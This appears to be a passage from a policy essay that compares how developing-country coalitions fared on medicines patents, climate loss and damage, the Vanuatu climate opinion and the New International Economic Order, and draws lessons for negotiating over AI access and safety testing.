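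*Reframing the issue*, a chapter by Odell and Susan Sell (Odell, 2006), describes these gains as significant and unexpected for a coalition without obvious power. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a law journal article, emphasises that the members stayed together throughout, which stopped the Americans and Europeans from outmanoeuvring them. A 2008 Oxford paper, summarised in The Communication Initiative's *Improving Access to Essential Medicines*, adds as an explanation that the coalition was large and eventually settled for what it could get. These explanations are compatible, and a single case cannot show which factor mattered most.

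A few hundred thousand people in developing countries were receiving AIDS medicines in the early 2000s, and more than 30 million people worldwide were by 2024. The declaration helped expand access by making governments and aid agencies less afraid to buy generics. But most of the money came from the Global Fund, founded in 2002, and an American programme that began in 2003. Indian companies could also make the older AIDS drugs without a licence, because those drugs were not patented there.

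The part of the declaration that required further negotiation went badly. TRIPS required firms to make drugs under compulsory licence mainly for their own country's market, so a country without drug factories had nowhere to buy them. In August 2003 WTO members agreed on a way to export such drugs. According to *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* (Morin and Gold, 2010), governments used the arrangement once over the next six years, to send 260,000 packs of an AIDS medicine from Canada to Rwanda.

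Morin and Gold interviewed 54 people involved and analysed more than 100 press releases and open letters to find out why negotiators accepted a procedure that many of them privately thought unworkable. They conclude that because everyone had publicly committed to finding a consensus, looking cooperative became more important than getting medicines to patients. A three-quarters majority could legally have settled how to interpret TRIPS, but no country asked for a vote, even when the United States was the only one still resisting. The same could easily happen with AI, where a host wants a declaration that everyone will sign.

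Individual governments also found the rights from Doha hard to use. *The Promise of Doha*, by the South African legal campaign group SECTION27, describes how the United States kept putting countries that tried to use them on a trade watch list. Developing countries had won these rights as a coalition and could have shared the pressure by issuing licences for the same medicine at the same time, but they never did.

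India and South Africa tried again in October 2020, when they asked the WTO to suspend patents and other protections on Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. More than 100 governments supported them. The WTO took 20 months to adopt a much narrower decision on vaccine patents, and by then the world had plenty of vaccine. Patents were also only part of the obstacle, because a factory needs the developer's know-how to make an mRNA vaccine, whereas a chemist can often work out how to copy a pill.

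### A climate fund with little money

"Loss and damage" means harm from climate change that emissions cuts and adaptation have not prevented. In 1991 Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, proposed on behalf of small islands that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool for such harm. Rich governments resisted for three decades, partly because they feared that accepting responsibility would expose them to unlimited claims. At the climate conference in Egypt in November 2022, the Group of 77 stayed united under the leadership of Pakistan, where floods had killed more than 1,700 people that year. The European Union gave way in the final days, and governments agreed to create a fund.

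Governments took another year to agree on how the fund would work (UNFCCC, *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*). At the Dubai conference in 2023, they pledged $661 million but made all contributions voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026) counted only about $144 million in new pledges over the following two years. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), citing documents for the fund's board, reports that by July 2026 the fund had $474 million available, while countries had requested $2.8 billion. It adds that donors had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges and had signed for another $128 million but not paid it.

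Communities had received nothing by then, according to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026), which blames much of the delay on the World Bank's role in running the fund. The board put off its first regular approvals until a meeting on 15–18 December 2026. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that rich countries had wanted to wait even longer. In October the board made an exception for Nepal after a flood disaster and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, less than 0.5% of the $4.7 billion that Nepal needs for recovery (The Kathmandu Post, *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs*, 2026).

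At the 2022 climate conference, developing countries could refuse to approve the final text unless it included a loss and damage fund. Once the fund existed and they needed donors to fill it, they had no comparable threat. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, they asked for a sentence calling on developed countries to make substantial new contributions. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the final text omitted even a weaker phrase about adequate and predictable resources. Governments that want a UN fund for AI capacity will probably face the same problem unless they negotiate contributions along with the fund.

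### Vanuatu's question to the court

Vanuatu has about 330,000 people and no technology or market that large countries need. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021 and then formed a group of 18 countries, including Bangladesh, Sierra Leone, Costa Rica, Germany and New Zealand, to draft the question for the court.

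The question was what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm by failing to do it. This was simple enough to attract very different governments. The General Assembly can request an opinion by majority vote, so Vanuatu did not need every large emitter to agree. In March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request by consensus, with more than 130 co-sponsors.

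India, China, Saudi Arabia and the United States all urged the International Court of Justice not to go beyond the existing climate treaties. The court nevertheless ruled unanimously in July 2025 that states also have duties under general international law, including a duty to regulate companies, and that a state that breaches them may owe reparations. So the smallest developing countries won against the arguments of the two largest. The governments of large and small countries may have quite different interests even when both belong to the Global South.

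The opinion is not binding and has not produced any funding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts and negotiators can use it against governments that treat climate action as optional. A small state could similarly ask the court what a government must do to stop AI companies on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. The question would cover both cyberattacks and surveillance tools. But Vanuatu's campaign took six years from the students' proposal to the opinion, and it could draw on decades of climate science and several treaties. Judges would have much less research and law to draw on for AI.

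### The New International Economic Order

In May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order without a vote. Developing countries wanted control over foreign companies and natural resources, better and more stable prices for their commodities, cheaper access to technology, debt relief, more aid and more power in the international financial institutions. That December the Assembly passed a charter of states' economic rights by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among those voting against.

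Developing countries seemed able to make a strong threat. Oil exporters had roughly quadrupled their price over the previous winter, and other producers hoped to do the same with copper or bauxite. But high oil prices also hurt India and most of Africa, and the exporters would not hold back oil for years to win poorer countries a better price for tea. Many voters in rich countries saw the programme as a demand for their money during a recession, and few organisations there campaigned for it. After 1982 a debt crisis left many of the countries that supported the programme dependent on the lenders they had hoped to reform.

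A small fund for commodities survived, but negotiators abandoned UN codes of conduct for technology transfer and multinational companies after years of work. These failures are especially relevant to governments that now ask for AI technology on better terms.

India and Brazil led the developing countries in trade talks during this period. According to a report on trade coalitions by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2009), developing countries left the main bargaining to others by concentrating on exemptions and special preferences, and those others then kept agriculture and textiles out of the general reduction of trade barriers. A coalition on AI that asks only for training and cheap compute would run the same risk, since companies and rich governments could grant both and keep writing the safety rules.

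### What holds a coalition together

Narlikar (2003), in *International Trade and Developing Countries*, argues that successful coalitions are difficult to build and require substantial resources. Ismail, a former South African trade negotiator, summarises her view that coalitions hold together better when larger members compensate smaller ones, for instance by opening their markets, and when the group is big enough to have a real chance of success. Members are also less likely to defect, and opponents more likely to make concessions, when the coalition is willing to bargain.

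At Doha, India also belonged to a coalition that broke apart, the Like Minded Group. The group wanted dozens of changes to existing trade agreements and opposed talks on new subjects such as investment. In *The Strict Distributive Strategy for a Bargaining Coalition*, Narlikar and Odell use it as their example of a coalition that demands concessions and offers none. Its African members had another priority, a waiver that let the European Union keep giving their exports special treatment. Once they had it, they accepted the new round of trade talks. India held out almost alone on the last day and got a clarifying statement from the chairman.

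India later had more success by sharing the lead. It worked with Brazil in a coalition on farm trade from 2003, and *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) credits coordination led by India, Brazil and Egypt with much of the progress developing countries made at the WTO's 2005 Hong Kong meeting. The article also warns that developing countries' interests were becoming more diverse, which made such coalitions harder to maintain.

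| Campaign | Demand | Support in rich countries | What members could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 2001 | Narrow | Strong | Consent to trade talks | Declaration with legal weight |
| Like Minded Group, 2001 | Broad | Weak | Consent to trade talks | Chairman's statement |
| Covid-19 patents, 2020–22 | Fairly narrow | Strong among campaigners, divided among governments | Little | Late, limited decision |
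| Loss and damage, 2022 | One fund | Strong | Consent to the final text | Fund with little money |
| Vanuatu, 2019–25 | One question | Strong | Nothing, but it needed only a majority | Non-binding opinion |
| New economic order, 1974 | Very broad | Weak | Oil, which few members had | Resolutions and a small fund |

The table can't show how often weaker states succeed, because it contains well-known cases and campaigns that failed early are easy to overlook. But the two coalitions at Doha are a useful comparison because they met in the same place, had some of the same members and could withhold the same thing. The coalition with a narrow demand and public support did much better. Threats helped developing countries get texts and institutions, but did much less to get them money afterwards.

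### Which of these conditions AI meets

Developing countries could easily choose a narrow demand, such as published error rates for the models that public agencies buy. Trade law offers another option. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. It has exceptions, but a cautious trade ministry may be unsure whether they cover safety testing of AI. Members such as Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam could ask their partners to confirm that they do, which would be even closer to what happened at Doha.

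The moral case is harder to make for AI than it was for medicines. AIDS was killing millions of people, and campaigners could show the public two prices for the same treatment. Harm from AI is usually less visible, and proving that a model caused it is often difficult. The best equivalent may be a double standard in safety, such as a company selling a model that refuses dangerous requests in English but often answers them in Telugu. A voter in Ohio can understand why that is unfair, and is also put at risk by the gap.

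Western AIDS activists and African governments both wanted cheaper medicines. On AI, developing countries have potential allies in Western campaigners, but many of these campaigners want companies to slow down or restrict their most capable models, while developing countries want to use those models. The two groups could still work together on independent testing, which both support.

AI most clearly lacks the last condition. No negotiation on AI needs developing countries' consent as the trade round did in 2001, and the United States is content to have no global agreement. Public purchasing is a possible substitute, but governments would have to organise it themselves, and the unused licences after Doha are a discouraging precedent.

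### Where the comparison breaks down

A government that issued a compulsory licence for a drug in 2001 could get it from another manufacturer, because the patent described the invention and chemists at companies such as Cipla knew how to make it. This would not work for a closed AI model. If India suspended every intellectual property right in GPT or Claude, its engineers still would not have the model's learned parameters. A company can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers, but the copy is usually weaker, and the leading company's terms of use generally forbid it.

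Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent of generic drugs. A hospital in Accra can run one without asking its developer, just as it could once buy generic pills from Cipla. But a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas an open model is a different product and needs its own safety tests. The supply of open models also depends on companies that may stop publishing new versions. India changed its patent law to create a generic drug industry, but it cannot force a company in California or Hangzhou to release its next model. Open models can also endanger people other than the user if they are capable of planning cyberattacks, a risk that generic AIDS drugs do not carry.

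Dozens of drug companies joined the lawsuit against South Africa, but only a handful of companies make frontier AI models. This could help campaigners, who would have fewer companies to embarrass and could play one against another. But customers can lose access to a closed model at once, as the American order of June 2026 showed, whereas a drug company could not take back pills that a ministry had already bought.

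The biggest difference between medicines and AI is probably how quickly they become outdated. The 2003 decision on exporting medicines became a permanent part of TRIPS only in 2017, and several of the AIDS drugs at issue were still useful then. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so governments that spent two years negotiating access to one model could end up with an obsolete one. They would do better to negotiate a procedure that applies to every new release, such as a test in agreed languages, with access for the testers before launch.
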